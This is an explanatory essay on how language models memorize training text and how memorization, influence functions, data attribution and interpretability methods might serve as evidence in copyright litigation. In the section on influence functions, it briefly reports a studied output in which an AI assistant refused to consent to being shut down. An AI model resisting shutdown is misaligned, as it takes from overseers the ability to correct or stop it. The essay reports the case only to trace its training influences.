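The researchers first trained small models on random strings of 64 tokens. Each token came from a vocabulary of 2,048 and so carried 11 bits, which made 704 bits per string. Random strings have no grammar or meaning, so a model can predict one only by storing it. As they added strings, the total number of bits stored rose and then levelled off at an amount proportional to the number of weights, about 3.6 bits per weight. A model with 6.9 million weights held about 25 million bits, or some 36,000 strings. Using 32 bits instead of 16 to record each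 weight raised the average only from 3.5 to 3.8 bits per weight.

Morris and colleagues then trained models on real text, after removing duplicates. The models largely memorized small collections of text. Once a collection was too large for a model's capacity, the model stored fewer bits about each passage and began to do better on text it had not seen. The researchers suggest that a model with no room left has to save space by using what passages have in common. With enough data, the models reproduced training passages no more often than new ones.

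Learning improves here as memorization falls, but this can be consistent with Feldman, because a model can remember less of the average passage and still gain from remembering rare ones. Morris and colleagues also removed every duplicate, whereas commercial training data contains many copies of famous novels.

#### What would fit in 70 billion weights

At 3.6 bits per weight, a model with 70 billion weights could hold 252 billion bits, or about 31 gigabytes. Meta trained the Llama 3 models on about 15 trillion tokens. If a good model gives the average token a probability of 0.1, each token takes 3.3 bits, and the compressed training set would take about 6 terabytes. That is about 200 times the model's capacity, so the model can't have stored even 1% of the training set.

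A novel of 100,000 words has about 130,000 tokens, which take up about 54 kilobytes at 3.3 bits per token. The capacity of 31 gigabytes would be enough for more than half a million such novels, or about 50,000 as uncompressed text. At 3.3 bits per token, all of Books3, a collection of nearly 200,000 pirated books, would fit with space left over if its books were of that length.

The arithmetic therefore supports OpenAI's general claim that a model cannot be an archive of its training data, but it does not refute an author's claim that the model stored her book, because the space need not be shared equally, as with the pictures in Stable Diffusion. The calculation also does not show that a model did store that many books. A model needs its weights for grammar and facts too, and Llama 3.1 70B had memorized only about 0.6% of the passages in Books3.

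The figure of 3.6 bits is uncertain. Morris and colleagues measured capacity in models with at most 20 million weights, so the calculation for 70 billion weights extends their result by a factor of 3,500. Lemley and Cooper warn against treating the figure as a general fact about language models, as some news coverage did. *How Large Must a Model Be to Grok?* (2026) repeated the measurement with a different task, learning random labels, and found about 0.8 bits per weight. At that rate, a 70-billion-weight model could hold about 7 gigabytes, which is still enough for more than 100,000 compressed novels.

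### Measure, threshold and unit

To decide whether a model learned from a book or stored it, a court would first have to choose a measure. If the question is whether the weights contain the book, extraction probabilities are the relevant evidence, and the number of copies the developer used doesn't matter. Counterfactual memorization is more relevant if the question is what a particular act of copying caused. A developer that had downloaded one pirated copy of a famous novel could argue that its model would have memorized the novel anyway from copies elsewhere on the web. That might be true, but it would be a weak argument if the developer had also copied those without permission.

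The court would then need a threshold between learning and memorization, and even similar definitions put it in different places. *Understanding the Interplay between Memorization and Learning in Large Language Models* (2025) proposes a stricter version of counterfactual memorization, under which a text counts as memorized only when the model predicts it better than a model that never saw it does at any point in its training. Some texts that count as memorized under the looser definition count only as learned under the stricter one.

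Researchers usually set their thresholds for detecting memorization to avoid false alarms, even if they miss much of it. Cooper and colleagues say the field regards overclaiming as the worse mistake. An American civil court normally asks only whether something is more likely than not. By that standard, a ten-token match from a Wikipedia article in the training data would often be adequate proof of memorization, since guessing explains only about a quarter of such matches. However, ten tokens are unlikely to be protected by copyright.

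A strict threshold can also produce many false alarms when it is applied to a whole book. Testing *The Great Gatsby* takes about 27,000 overlapping passages. At a false-alarm rate of one in a thousand, about 27 of them would pass even if the model had never seen the book. Cooper and colleagues note that their guarantee covers each passage separately and does not limit the number of errors across many tests.

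How much a model appears to have stored may depend most on the unit measured. In the Wikipedia experiment, the model reproduced ten-token continuations about ten times as often as 50-token ones. But when the researchers subtracted what guessing would explain, at a false-alarm rate of 0.1%, they found more memorization with 50 tokens (2.64%) than with ten (1.06%). Similarly, Llama 3.1 70B stored almost nothing of Books3 as a whole, but virtually all of *1984*.

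The law gives some guidance on whether to examine individual works or the whole training corpus. The third fair use factor compares what the copier took with "the copyrighted work as a whole", and an author sues over her own works, so the individual work is the better unit for deciding whether a model contains a copy. The corpus is more relevant to the developer's purpose, because developers don't train general models for the sake of one book.

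No statute fixes the measure or the threshold, and each side's expert will prefer the ones that help their client. A judge could reduce this problem by having the experts agree on the test before anyone runs it. Agreeing in advance also matters statistically, because the false-alarm rate that Cooper and colleagues calculate is valid only if the researcher has chosen the procedure and the acceptable rate of false alarms without looking at the scores. The scores of the control texts then determine the threshold.

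## Tracing an output to the works behind it

An extraction test starts with a text the expert already has. An author who finds that a chatbot has written a story much like hers, in different words, instead starts with the output and wants to know which works it came from.

Copyright forbids copying, so a writer who independently produces the same passage does not infringe. James Grimmelmann says in MIT's *When AI art has no author* (2026) that if researchers could reliably trace outputs to training data, courts would know whether a resemblance came from copying or coincidence. Tracing also appeals to the intuition that a story drawing on one novel looks like taking, while one drawing a little on thousands looks like the work of someone well read. *Foundation Models and Fair Use* (2023) proposed a filter based on this intuition that would block any output relying heavily on a single source,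 and *Who Owns the Output?* (2025) suggests using attribution as forensic evidence in infringement suits.

Attribution could also affect how much an author recovers. In the United States, copyright owners can claim an infringer's profits from the infringement. *Talkin' 'Bout AI Generation* (2023) argues that an author who proves only that her work was in the training data has not shown that any profits came from her work.

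### Influence functions

The direct way to find out what a text contributed is to train the model again without it. As with counterfactual memorization, this costs too much for a commercial model. Koh and Liang (2017), in *Understanding Black-box Predictions via Influence Functions*, adapted a shortcut from 1970s statistics that avoids retraining.

Training looks for the weights $\theta$ that make the average loss $J$ on $N$ training texts as small as possible. Call the best weights $\theta^*$. The slope of $J$ is zero there, because otherwise a small change in some weight would lower the loss further. Now suppose that training counts one text, $z$, slightly more than the others, by adding its loss $L(z,\theta)$ again, multiplied by a tiny number $\epsilon$. The best weights shift by a small amount $\Delta$, and at the new best point the slope is again zero:

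$$\nabla J(\theta^*+\Delta)+\epsilon\,\nabla L(z,\theta^*+\Delta)=0$$

For a small shift, the first term is approximately $H\Delta$. Here $H$ is the Hessian, a table of how the slope for each weight changes when any weight changes. The second term is approximately $\epsilon\,\nabla L(z,\theta^*)$. Solving for the shift gives

$$\Delta\approx-\epsilon\,H^{-1}\nabla L(z,\theta^*)$$

Let $f(\theta)$ be the log-probability that the model gives to the output in question. When the weights shift by $\Delta$, it changes by about $\nabla f(\theta^*)^{\top}\Delta$. Dividing by $\epsilon$ leaves the influence function:

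$$\mathcal{I}(z)=-\nabla f(\theta^*)^{\top}\,H^{-1}\,\nabla L(z,\theta^*)$$

The gradient of the output, $\nabla f$, lists how fast the output's log-probability rises as each weight increases. The gradient of the example's loss, $\nabla L$, does the same for the loss on $z$, and training on $z$ moves the weights in the opposite direction. The inverse Hessian, $H^{-1}$, accounts for the rest of the training data by shrinking weight changes that would worsen the predictions on many other texts. Multiplying the result by $1/N$ estimates the effect of adding one copy of $z$, and multiplying it by $-1/N$ estimates the effect of removing one.

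#### An example with two texts

Suppose the training data consists of text A, "the sky turned crimson", and text B, "the sky turned red". The model has a single weight $\theta$. After "the sky turned", it gives "crimson" the probability $p=1/(1+e^{-\theta})$ and "red" the remainder. The average loss is lowest at $\theta=0$, where each word has a probability of 0.5. At that point the gradient of A's loss is −0.5, the gradient of B's loss is 0.5, the Hessian is 0.25, and the gradient of the log-probability of "crimson" is 0.5. The influences on the output "crimson" are therefore

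$$\mathcal{I}(A)=-0.5\times\frac{1}{0.25}\times(-0.5)=1,\qquad \mathcal{I}(B)=-0.5\times\frac{1}{0.25}\times0.5=-1$$

The estimated effects have the right signs, since training on A makes the model more likely to write "crimson" and training on B makes it less likely. Their sizes are less reliable. With two texts, adding a second copy of A is estimated to raise the log-probability by 0.5, which would take the probability of "crimson" from 0.5 to 0.82, but retraining on two copies of A and one of B gives 0.67. Removing A is estimated to lower the probability to 0.30, but a model trained only on B would never write "crimson".

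The formula works much better for small changes. If the data has 1,000 copies of each text, the formula predicts that one more copy of A will raise the probability from 0.5 to 0.50025, and retraining gives the same figure. But each copy of A now has almost no influence, even though the model learned "crimson" only from copies of A.

### Scaling up to language models

Koh and Liang tested the method on a small model that recognises handwritten digits. They removed training images, retrained the model, and found that the method had closely predicted the resulting changes.

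Influence functions are much harder to apply to language models. The Hessian has a row and a column for every weight, so for a model with 52 billion weights it would have about $2.7\times10^{21}$ entries. The derivation also assumes that training stopped at the exact minimum, which developers do not reach. *Studying Large Language Model Generalization with Influence Functions* (Grosse, Bae and colleagues, 2023) handles both problems by approximation. It replaces the Hessian with a related matrix that can always be inverted, and estimates that matrix with EK-FAC (eigenvalue-corrected Kronecker-factored approximate curvature).

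EK-FAC ignores interactions between layers. Within each layer, it replaces the full table with two small ones, one for the layer's inputs and one for the gradients at its outputs, and then corrects the scale of the result. A layer with 1,000 inputs and 1,000 outputs has a million weights, so its full table would have a trillion entries. Each small table has a million.

With the substitute matrix, the score no longer estimates what would happen if someone retrained the model without a text, but how the finished model would respond to a push towards that text while its other predictions and its weights stayed close to where they were. Grosse and colleagues checked their scores against this response and found a good match on a model with 810 million weights, but they did not test how well the response reflects training. *Where's the Indirect Evidence?* (2026), a study of how models learn grammar,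 also warns against reading influence as a prediction of retraining.

Even with EK-FAC, scoring every training text for one output would take about as much computation as training the model. Grosse and colleagues therefore scanned samples of at least 10 million passages, so they probably missed some of the most influential passages.

#### What the first large studies found

Grosse and colleagues studied four models with between 810 million and 52 billion weights. In one output they examined, an AI assistant refused to consent to being shut down. For the smallest model, the most influential training passages merely shared words with the refusal, such as "continue" and "existing", and one was about bishops in colonial America. For the largest, the most influential passage was a scene from a science fiction novel in which a scientist says goodbye to a lonely computer named Hal. Another top passage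 described a man close to death in a desert.

Grosse and colleagues found that influence was uneven but rarely came from a single passage. In the model with 22 billion weights, the top 1% of passages accounted for 12% to 52% of the total positive influence, depending on the output. On their scale, a score of 1 means that one more copy of a passage would multiply the output's probability by about 2.7, and scores above 0.1 were rare. They concluded that typical answers do not come from copying a handful of texts.

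They also tested outputs the model had certainly memorized, such as the Gettysburg Address and the opening line of *Anna Karenina*. The most influential passages always contained the exact words, so the method can find a source. But the top passage for the Gettysburg Address scored 0.452, while the top one for Tolstoy's line, a review of another novel that quotes it, scored only 0.009. One more copy of that review in the training data would make the model less than 1% more likely to finish the sentence. Grosse and colleagues do not explain the gap. The Tolstoy continuation is much shorter, so its likelihood has less room to increase, and the model may have seen the line so often that another copy has little effect.

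Ruis, Mozes and colleagues (2024), in *Procedural Knowledge in Pretraining Drives Reasoning in Large Language Models*, used EK-FAC to score 5 million documents for their influence on answers by two models from Cohere, with 7 billion and 35 billion weights. They compared questions that asked for facts, such as the height of the tallest mountain, with questions that required simple mathematics, such as finding the slope of a line between two points.

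For factual questions, the 500 most influential documents contained the answer 55% of the time in the smaller model and 30% of the time in the larger. For mathematical questions, they contained it 7.4% of the time and never, respectively, although some of the answers were elsewhere in the sample. The documents that influenced mathematical answers tended to show the method instead, such as code that calculates a slope. Documents that influenced the answer to one slope question usually influenced the answers to others, whereas each factual answer depended on its own set of documents.

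Ruis and colleagues describe this as learning a procedure rather than retrieving an answer. Each document also had less influence on the mathematical answers than on the factual ones. In the larger model, however, the top documents accounted for a slightly larger share of the total influence for mathematics than for facts, so the influence was not necessarily spread more evenly. The sample was a small part of the training data and may have missed rare but highly influential documents.

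The comparison is of limited use in a copyright case, because copyright protects neither facts nor procedures, and both kinds of answer drew on material that anyone may use. An answer about the year Yale's Beinecke Library opened, one of the questions in the study, might depend on a single web page, but copyright doesn't protect the date. A model can also recite Tolstoy's sentence word for word even though no single page has much influence on the output. The number of sources behind an output is therefore a poor guide to whether the model copied someone's expression.

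### Checking the scores by retraining

Until recently, few researchers had checked whether influence scores for language models picked out the right texts. *Under the Influence* (Sindlinger, Güven and colleagues, 2026) did so by training pairs of models, one on all the data and the other on the same data without the sentences that had a particular property, such as a type of grammatical construction or a statement that Warsaw is the capital of Poland. If only the first model learned the construction or the fact, the removed sentences must have taught it, and a good scoring method should rank them highly.

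Researchers tested three versions of the method on models trained on up to 5.6 billion tokens. The high-scoring sentences were relevant on average but often lacked the property in question, though they may still have helped the model in some other way. The results also varied with the method and the kind of property. An expert who told a court that the top-ranked text was *the* source of an output would go well beyond this evidence.

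Retraining is itself a noisy standard because a model's starting weights and the order of its training data are partly random, so two models trained on identical data will differ. *Distributional Training Data Attribution* (2025) trained a small network on data about concrete and removed one example at a time. The effects of single removals were too small to distinguish from the random variation, and predictions of them matched the measured effects only after averaging over a very large number of retrained networks. If a developer in a court case retrained its model without a novel and got a different story, this would prove little, because retraining with the novel would probably have produced a different story too.

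Other researchers avoid this problem by removing many texts at once. They train models on random subsets of the data, then check how well the scores predict each model's performance on a test passage. *STRIDE* (2026) did this with 256 subsets for each of four models, the largest of which had 1.38 billion weights. Ranking texts by the words they share with the output gave correlations of only 0.08 to 0.10, where 1 would be perfect. STRIDE's method did better than every earlier method it was compared with and took 9.9 hours on the largest model.

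*Scaling Influence Functions in LLMs through Eigenbasis-Corrected One-Bit Gradient Projection* (2026) compresses the gradients to reduce the computing resources needed. Its retraining test removed up to 300 of the highest-scoring passages, but each run started from GPT-2's finished weights and added a little more training. The test therefore measured how those passages affected the extra training, not the original model. None of these tests used a model close to the size of a commercial chatbot.

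### Matching outputs to training text

A simpler approach is to search the training data for the output's own words. *OLMoTrace* (2025) does this for the OLMo models, whose developers publish their data. It highlights every long passage in an answer that appears word for word in the training text and shows the source documents. Searching trillions of tokens for matches to an answer of about 450 tokens takes 4.5 seconds on average.

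An exact match is easier to explain to a jury than an inverse Hessian, and the other side can check it by comparing the texts. But it shows only that the words were in the training data. The model may have produced a common phrase without relying on that document. *LLMs Can Leak Training Data But Do They Want To?* (2026) points out that OLMoTrace joins overlapping matches, which can create a passage that doesn't appear in full anywhere in the data.

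Small changes can also defeat the search. *Efficient and Scalable Provenance Tracking for LLM-Generated Code Snippets* (2026) found that OLMoTrace often failed to rank the true source of a piece of code first after the variables were renamed, because each new name broke the match into short fragments that many other documents shared. Changing the names of a novel's characters would presumably have a similar effect. Outsiders also cannot run such a search on data that a company keeps secret.

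### Pictures that no single work explains

In *Outputs of generative diffusion models are often unattributable*, Dai and Gifford (2026) avoided approximation by building image generators from which they could delete a work completely. The generators were diffusion models, which turn random noise into a picture step by step, as Stable Diffusion does.

Each of their generators averages the predictions of several smaller models trained on different parts of the data. With 744 artists and twelve small models, for example, each artist's pictures can go to a different group of six models, because there are 924 such groups. To remove one artist, the researchers switch off that artist's six models. Every other artist's work remains in at least one of the other six, because no two artists have the same group.

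Dai and Gifford then generated a picture, removed each artist in turn, and generated it again from the same random noise. The largest change caused by any one removal is the picture's "counterfactual radius". If it is small, no single artist made much difference. They built 24 generators with between 256 and 162,770 training images. The radius shrank steadily as the training data grew, whether they removed single images, all the photographs of one person or all the works of one artist.

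A generator trained on 50,000 artworks produced a picture whose closest match in the training data was a view of Castel Gandolfo by the eighteenth-century painter Thomas Jones. Removing all of Jones's work left the picture largely unchanged, so a court that relied only on the closest match would have named the wrong source. *Computational Copyright* (2023) found a similar result for music. Three measures of how alike two pieces are had almost no correlation with the effect of removing training pieces and retraining.

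Dai and Gifford repeated the experiment with ordinary retraining, which took 1,282 models, and got the same pattern. The test used at most 1,024 images of handwritten digits, so it only weakly supports conclusions about commercial generators. They suspect that the effect comes from repetition in the data, since a model can learn the same features from many pictures, and that language models may behave the same way, but nobody has shown this yet.

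They suggest that their results appear to refute "access", meaning the defendant's opportunity to copy the work, which plaintiffs often have to prove. This goes too far, because a company that downloaded Jones's paintings had access to them whatever its generator later produced. The study also does not rule out copying in particular cases. Dai and Gifford note that commercial image models produce near-identical copies of training pictures about once in a million outputs. The portrait of Ann Graham Lotz is one such copy.

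Sag has already cited their results in the New York litigation, in the part of his brief that disputes the authors' claims of market harm. Grimmelmann is more cautious and concludes from them that attribution will probably fail for the models that matter and that courts will need other ways to assess copying.

### Influence as evidence in court

A high influence score for a novel would not prove infringement. The score measures how much the novel affected the output, but infringement also requires the output to be substantially similar to protected parts of the work. The scene with Hal influenced the assistant's refusal to be shut down, but the refusal repeated none of the scene's plot or prose. A novel might even raise the probability of a sentence by teaching the model how to use commas.

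A low score would not clear the developer either. In the two-text example, each of the 1,000 copies of A had almost no influence, and even the sum of their scores greatly understated the effect of removing them all. Counterfactual memorization can likewise give a copy of a famous novel a low score when the training data contains hundreds of others. Tort law has dealt with a similar problem in cases where two separately started fires merge and burn down a house that either would have destroyed. Removing one fire would not have saved the house, yet American courts have generally been willing to hold the person who set it liable. A court could treat duplicate copies of a novel the same way.

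Opposing experts could also attack the scores on several grounds. Whoever calculates them has to choose a substitute for the Hessian, which layers to include, which sample of the training data to search and how to adjust for texts with unusually large gradients. Grosse and colleagues found that a sentence stating who the first president was had much less influence when it put the name before the office. They could not tell whether the model learns so little from the reversed sentence or whether the method misses what it learns. Serrà, Goswami and colleagues (2026) say in *Training Data Attribution in Diffusion Models via Mirrored Unlearning and Noise-Consistent Skew* that existing methods for image models are not reliable or robust enough for practical use. A developer can also shift the scores through its own later training, as Keating, Torp and colleagues (2026) showed in *FU-AUTHOR* for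 methods that others have proposed for paying authors.

An expert would need both the model's weights and its training data to calculate a work's influence on an output, but could calculate the probability the model assigns to the author's own text from the weights alone.

#### Comparing groups of works

Supporters of attribution can reply that rankings can be useful without identifying a single source. Judge Chhabria wanted to know how much of a model's ability to produce competing books came from training on copyrighted ones. That question concerns thousands of works together, and removing them all can have an effect larger than the random variation between training runs. Dai and Gifford say their findings do not rule out attribution to large groups. *GUDA*, a method for image generators, estimates the effect of leaving out a whole style or category by briefly training the finished model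 further instead of retraining it from scratch.

Early evidence on ranking groups of texts by influence is mixed. *Utility-Aware Data Pricing* (2026) averaged the influence of the documents from each source and compared the resulting ranking with one obtained by training a small model without each source. In several subject areas, sources that ranked higher by one method tended to rank lower by the other. These tests were small and preliminary, but they suggest that a court should prefer the retraining experiment wherever the developer can afford to run it at a reduced scale.

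Group comparisons also suit some plaintiffs better than others. *The New York Times* owns millions of articles and Getty a huge archive, so removing their works might change a model measurably. A novelist with three books would have to join a class action, and *Talkin' 'Bout AI Generation* gives this as one reason so many of the lawsuits are class actions. But Cooper and colleagues found that memorization varies too much from book to book for a class to share evidence of it.

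## Looking for stored text inside the weights

An extraction test shows which texts a model can produce, and an influence score estimates which works affected an output, but neither shows which of the model's weights hold a text. Interpretability researchers, who study how models compute their outputs, have been looking for those weights. If an expert could identify the weights that hold a chapter of a novel, a court could decide whether the model contains the chapter without the parties arguing about prompts, refusals and filters.

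A language model processes text in a series of layers, each with two main kinds of component. Attention heads carry information from earlier tokens to the current one, for example from an opening bracket to the point where the bracket must close. A feed-forward network then processes each position separately, using thousands of units called neurons. Researchers have searched both components for memorized text.

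### Disabling parts of a model

Stoehr, Gordon and colleagues (2024), in *Localizing Paragraph Memorization in Language Models*, studied GPT-Neo 125M, a small open model. They found 442 passages of training text that it could reproduce in the standard 50-token extraction test. They then calculated which weights mattered most to reproducing these passages and adjusted only the top 0.1%, aiming to stop the model reproducing them without affecting other text. This worked at least as well as adjusting every weight, while adjusting a random 0.1% failed.

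One attention head in a low layer responded mainly to the rarest words in the prompt, such as "Washington" and "Subscribe" in a newsletter advertisement. When the researchers replaced the single word "email" in that advertisement, about twenty tokens before the continuation began, the model recited only the first five tokens of the continuation correctly. They suggest that the model may use a passage's rare words to identify it and look up the rest.

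Chang, Thomason and Jia (2023), in *Do Localization Methods Actually Localize Memorized Data in LLMs?*, tested whether such searches find the right place. They forced a model to store a new sentence in weights they had chosen, and all five search methods they tested showed some ability to find those weights. They also tried the methods on passages that models had memorized in ordinary training. In Pythia 6.9B, switching off the 0.5% of neurons that the best method identified erased 57.7% of the target passage's tokens on average. Those neurons also contributed to other memorized passages, so an expert could tell a court which neurons the model needs to recite a passage, but not that those neurons hold that passage alone.

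Locating facts poses a similar problem. In *Does Localization Inform Editing?*, Hase et al. (2023) found that they could change a fact in a model by editing weights other than those where search methods had located it. A successful edit is therefore weak evidence that the fact was stored in the edited weights.

#### One head for many passages

The most recent work has stopped recitation by disabling much smaller parts of a model. Eichin, Mondorf and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Forget! Decomposing the Training Dynamics of Memorization in Language Models*, calculated how much each weight in the Pythia models contributed to learning 64 memorized passages. In a version with 1 billion weights, setting well under 0.1% of the weights to zero stopped almost all the recitation and barely changed the loss on other text. In versions of up to 1 billion weights, disabling a single attention head was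 enough. *Fewer Heads, Fewer Memories* (2026) also reports that removing attention heads suppresses recitation in Pythia and GPT-2 XL.

Disabling a component can show that recitation depends on it, but showing that the text is stored there takes further evidence. A computer with a broken screen can't display a novel, even though the file is intact. Eichin and colleagues found that the changes by which the model learned the passages were spread across its layers, though strongest in the lower ones. Because the model needs the head to recite every passage, the head looks more like a means of retrieval than the place where the passages are stored.

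The study also helps explain why repetition matters. Training on other data kept pushing the weights away from what the model had learned about frequently repeated passages, so the model needed to see them again to retain them. This fits with how the Hubble models forgot planted texts that appeared only early in training. Other data interfered much less with passages that the model memorized after five or fewer appearances.

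### Recitation and ordinary language skills

Huang, Yang and Potts (2024), in *Demystifying Verbatim Memorization in Large Language Models*, doubted that models have a dedicated mechanism for reciting text. They took partly trained Pythia models and continued training them with and without a set of extra passages. The passages came from web pages published after the rest of the data and were repeated at a controlled rate. The models trained without them served as controls.

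In a small Pythia model, the second version correctly predicted about a quarter of the tokens that the first version recited. For the remaining tokens, the researchers copied the first version's internal activity into the second, one layer at a time. This often made the second version produce the next token of a passage it had never seen, but almost never the next four tokens. In most layers, more than half of the successful copies still worked when the second version processed the copied activity with its own attention heads or feed-forward network. A few low layers differed more between the two versions, and the researchers think these layers probably store some of the memorized information.

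Huang and colleagues conclude that a model may memorize information about some of the tokens in a passage and fill in the others using its general knowledge of language. Their other results fit this account. Later versions of the same model, which were better at predicting text in general, memorized longer stretches. Shuffling the words of a passage, which removes grammatical cues, usually made it harder for the models to memorize.

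A developer could use this in court. Lemley and Cooper think a model probably isn't a copy if it only has information that could be used to produce one and assembles the text on the fly. "Reconstructed token by token" seems to describe such a model. But the second model had nearly the same language skills and could not write the passages, so training on them must have put something specific into the first model's weights. Relying on shared machinery doesn't rule out storage either, since each compressed photograph stores its own image even though the same software opens them all.

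Experiments on forgetting support the same conclusion. Huang and colleagues tested three methods for making a model forget a passage, including the one that adjusts 0.1% of the weights. They tried about a thousand variations on each original prompt, starting at a different point in the passage or replacing a word with a similar one. For two of the methods, these variations raised the share of passages they could still extract in full from 22% to 56%. The third method, which switches off neurons, resisted the variations better but often made the model repeat itself. A developer therefore can't prove to a judge that a passage is gone just by showing that the model fails to recite it after such a procedure.

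### Separating shared directions from private ones

These studies started with particular passages and looked for the parts of the model responsible for them. In *From Memorization to Reasoning in the Spectrum of Loss Curvature* (2025), Merullo, Vatsavaya and colleagues at the interpretability company Goodfire instead sorted the contents of the weights by how many different texts the model uses them for.

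Their method uses the Hessian, the table on which influence functions also depend. Imagine changing many weights at once in fixed proportions. Each such combination is a direction, and its curvature measures how sharply the loss rises as the weights move away from their trained values. For a whole collection of $N$ texts, the curvature in a direction $v$ is the average over the texts:

$$h(v)=\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}h_i(v)$$

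Suppose there are 10,000 texts. A direction that encodes a point of grammar might have a curvature of 1 for every text, so its average is 1. A direction that the model uses only to recite one poem might have a curvature of 500 for that poem, because a slight change ruins the recitation, and zero for everything else. Its average is 0.05, so it is flatter on average than the grammar direction. Earlier research had linked memorization to high curvature because it looked at one example at a time.

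By the same arithmetic, the method should work worst on text that recurs constantly, such as licence notices. If 100 of the 10,000 texts contained the poem, its direction would average 5 and look like shared structure.

#### How the edit works

Merullo and colleagues ran about 20 million tokens of text through OLMo 2 7B. For each matrix of weights in the feed-forward networks, they recorded the patterns of activity coming in and the gradients on the output side. From these they approximated the Hessian with two small tables per matrix, as EK-FAC does. Each direction then pairs an input pattern $j$ with an output pattern $i$, and its curvature is approximately

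$$\Pi_{ij}=\lambda_i\,\mu_j$$

Here $\mu_j$ measures how strongly the input pattern occurs in the data, and $\lambda_i$ measures how strongly the loss responds to the output pattern. In three of the model's 32 layers, the researchers ranked the directions by $\Pi_{ij}$, kept the top-ranked ones that together made up 60% of the total, and set the rest to zero.

The ranking depends only on how the model handles ordinary data, so it doesn't require a list of memorized texts. The researchers did, however, use memorized passages to choose which layers to edit.

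Before the edit, the model could continue 99.9% of a set of memorized training passages exactly for 48 tokens. After it, the figure was 3.4%. For famous historical quotations, the rate fell from 99.9% to 16.1%. The model may have reproduced more of the quotations because they are so widely repeated, but that test was also easier, requiring only eight tokens. Another method, which uses a list of memorized passages to learn what to suppress, did nearly as well on the training passages (6.0%), but the model still reproduced 60% of the quotations.

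#### What else the model lost

The edit made the model somewhat worse at predicting ordinary text. Its average uncertainty rose from the equivalent of choosing among 19 equally likely tokens to 23. Its other abilities declined by different amounts.

| Task | Score after the edit, as a share of the original |
|---|---|
| Logical reasoning | 95–106% |
| Answering questions with the source text supplied | 93–99% |
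| Answering factual questions from memory | 74–86% |
| Mathematics | 66–74% |
| Reciting memorized text | 3–16% |

In one arithmetic problem, the edited model followed the same steps as the original and calculated that three cities had 20, 80 and 160 sheep, but then added them up to 220 instead of 260. The edit also reduced accuracy on rare facts more than on common ones. Accuracy at naming companies' chief executives fell by 78%, while accuracy at naming countries' largest cities hardly changed.

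Merullo and colleagues say they can only speculate about why arithmetic depends on the flat directions. The model may have memorized sums, or it may use precise machinery that it needs for few other texts. The method finds what the model rarely uses, which includes both stored sentences and specialised skills.

An experiment on image classifiers gives clearer evidence that the edit removes memorized information, because the researchers knew what the model had to memorize. They gave random labels to 10% of the training photographs, so the model could learn those labels only by storing them. Before the edit, the model gave the stored wrong label for 81.6% of these photographs and the correct label for 10.5%. After the edit, it gave the stored wrong label for 3.5% and the correct label for 66.5%. Its accuracy on new photographs also improved. The model had learned enough to recognise many of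 the relabelled photographs, but the memorized labels had kept it from classifying them correctly.

This result can be reconciled with Huang and colleagues' finding that recitation uses ordinary language skills. They mostly compared whole components, while the curvature method divides each component into directions. One feed-forward network can contain some directions that nearly every text uses and others that only a few texts use.

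#### Did the model need to keep the text?

Judge Alsup was willing to excuse copies inside a model if training reasonably required them, while the Munich court thought that keeping lyrics there did not serve analysis. Both views depend partly on whether a model could work without what it retains, and the curvature experiment is among the few that bear on this.

An author could argue from this experiment that the recitation was unnecessary, because the model could reason about as well after losing nearly all its ability to recite. A developer could reply that the same edit removed a quarter or more of the model's mathematical ability and some of its knowledge of facts, which nobody owns. The experiment doesn't settle the argument because the edit reduced all three together. It also began with a finished model, so it doesn't show that a developer could have trained an equally good one that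 never memorized the passages.

The edit may be more useful as a remedy. A court might prefer an order to suppress recitation over an order to destroy the model, particularly as this method doesn't need a list of every infringing passage. But Merullo and colleagues don't claim to have removed memories completely, and they expect that further training could bring some back. When they moved the starting point of the prompts, the average length of an exact match rose from 6.6 to 13.3 tokens. Matches of that length are far shorter than a page, but they suggest that traces remain.

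#### Recall is not a separate department

Reasoning is sometimes part of how a model recalls facts. This makes it less likely that interpretability will eventually separate the part of a model that recalls from the part that reasons, which lawyers might want in order to assign copyright liability only to the first. *Thinking to Recall* (2026) found that models that reason before answering can retrieve facts they practically never produce otherwise. The extra tokens give the model more room for computation, and stating related facts helps it reach the right one.

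Beckmann (2026), in *Deep Learning Models Also Recall Features*, argues that recall is a general operation in neural networks. When a layer multiplies its input by a matrix of weights, one can read this as retrieving stored information, with the input determining how much of each item to retrieve. On this reading, a model retrieves stored information whenever it writes anything, even a sentence no one has written before, so testimony that it does so would be true but of little help to a jury.

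### Probes, features and circuits

Other methods examine a model's activity while it is writing. A probe is a classifier that researchers train on this activity to detect some property of the text. *Guess or Recall?* (2025) similarly trained a type of network often used for images to recognise memorization from patterns in Pythia's attention heads. Eichin and colleagues trained a simpler classifier on measurements of how each passage affected the weights. Fairly early in the language model's training, the classifier could tell memorized passages from others with about 91% accuracy, compared with 50% for guessing. A developer might use such a warning to change the training before it finished. However, the test covered only 128 passages, and the researchers say their measurements would be infeasible for a whole training set.

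A probe detects only what it was trained to detect, so researchers have also looked for ways to discover what a model represents without deciding in advance what to look for. Single neurons are a poor guide because most respond to several unrelated things. A sparse autoencoder is a second network trained to represent the model's activity using only a few "features" at a time from a very large set. Many features correspond to something a person can name, such as a word, a place or a mood. A feature that responds to mentions of a fictional wizard would show that the model can recognise him, but would not contain the sentences that describe him.

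Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025), in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, used a related tool with 30 million features to study Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku. They built a replacement model in which features stand in for neurons, then drew graphs showing which features led to other features and to an output. They checked the graphs by suppressing or adding features in the original model and observing what it wrote.

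#### Planning a rhyme

In one experiment, the researchers gave Claude the first line of a couplet, "He saw a carrot and had to grab it", and Claude wrote a second line ending in "rabbit". In the graph, features for "rabbit" and "habit" were already active at the line break, before Claude had written any of the second line, though a model that predicts one token at a time might be expected to look for a rhyme only at the end. When the researchers suppressed those features and added one for "green", the likely last word changed. Doing the same at any other point in the line had no effect.

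This is good evidence that Claude can write a line of verse using a general skill, since the researchers could change its choice of ending by swapping features. It supports the claim by defenders of AI training that a model writes its own sentences. *What's the plan?* (Maar, Paperno and colleagues, 2026) has since proposed much simpler tests for this kind of planning, in rhymes and in answers to questions.

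The graph gives no evidence about what else the weights hold. A model that can plan a rhyme could also have memorized a thousand poems, and the same planning might help it recite them. The graph also does not establish that the line about the rabbit was new. Checking this would require searching the training data, which Anthropic does not publish.

One output can also have several causes. When Lindsey and colleagues asked Claude for the capital of the state containing Dallas, the graph showed it working out that the state was Texas and then that the capital was Austin, with a shortcut operating at the same time. A passage could likewise come partly from composition and partly from memory, so a court that asked an expert to choose one would get a misleading answer.

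### Interpretability evidence at trial

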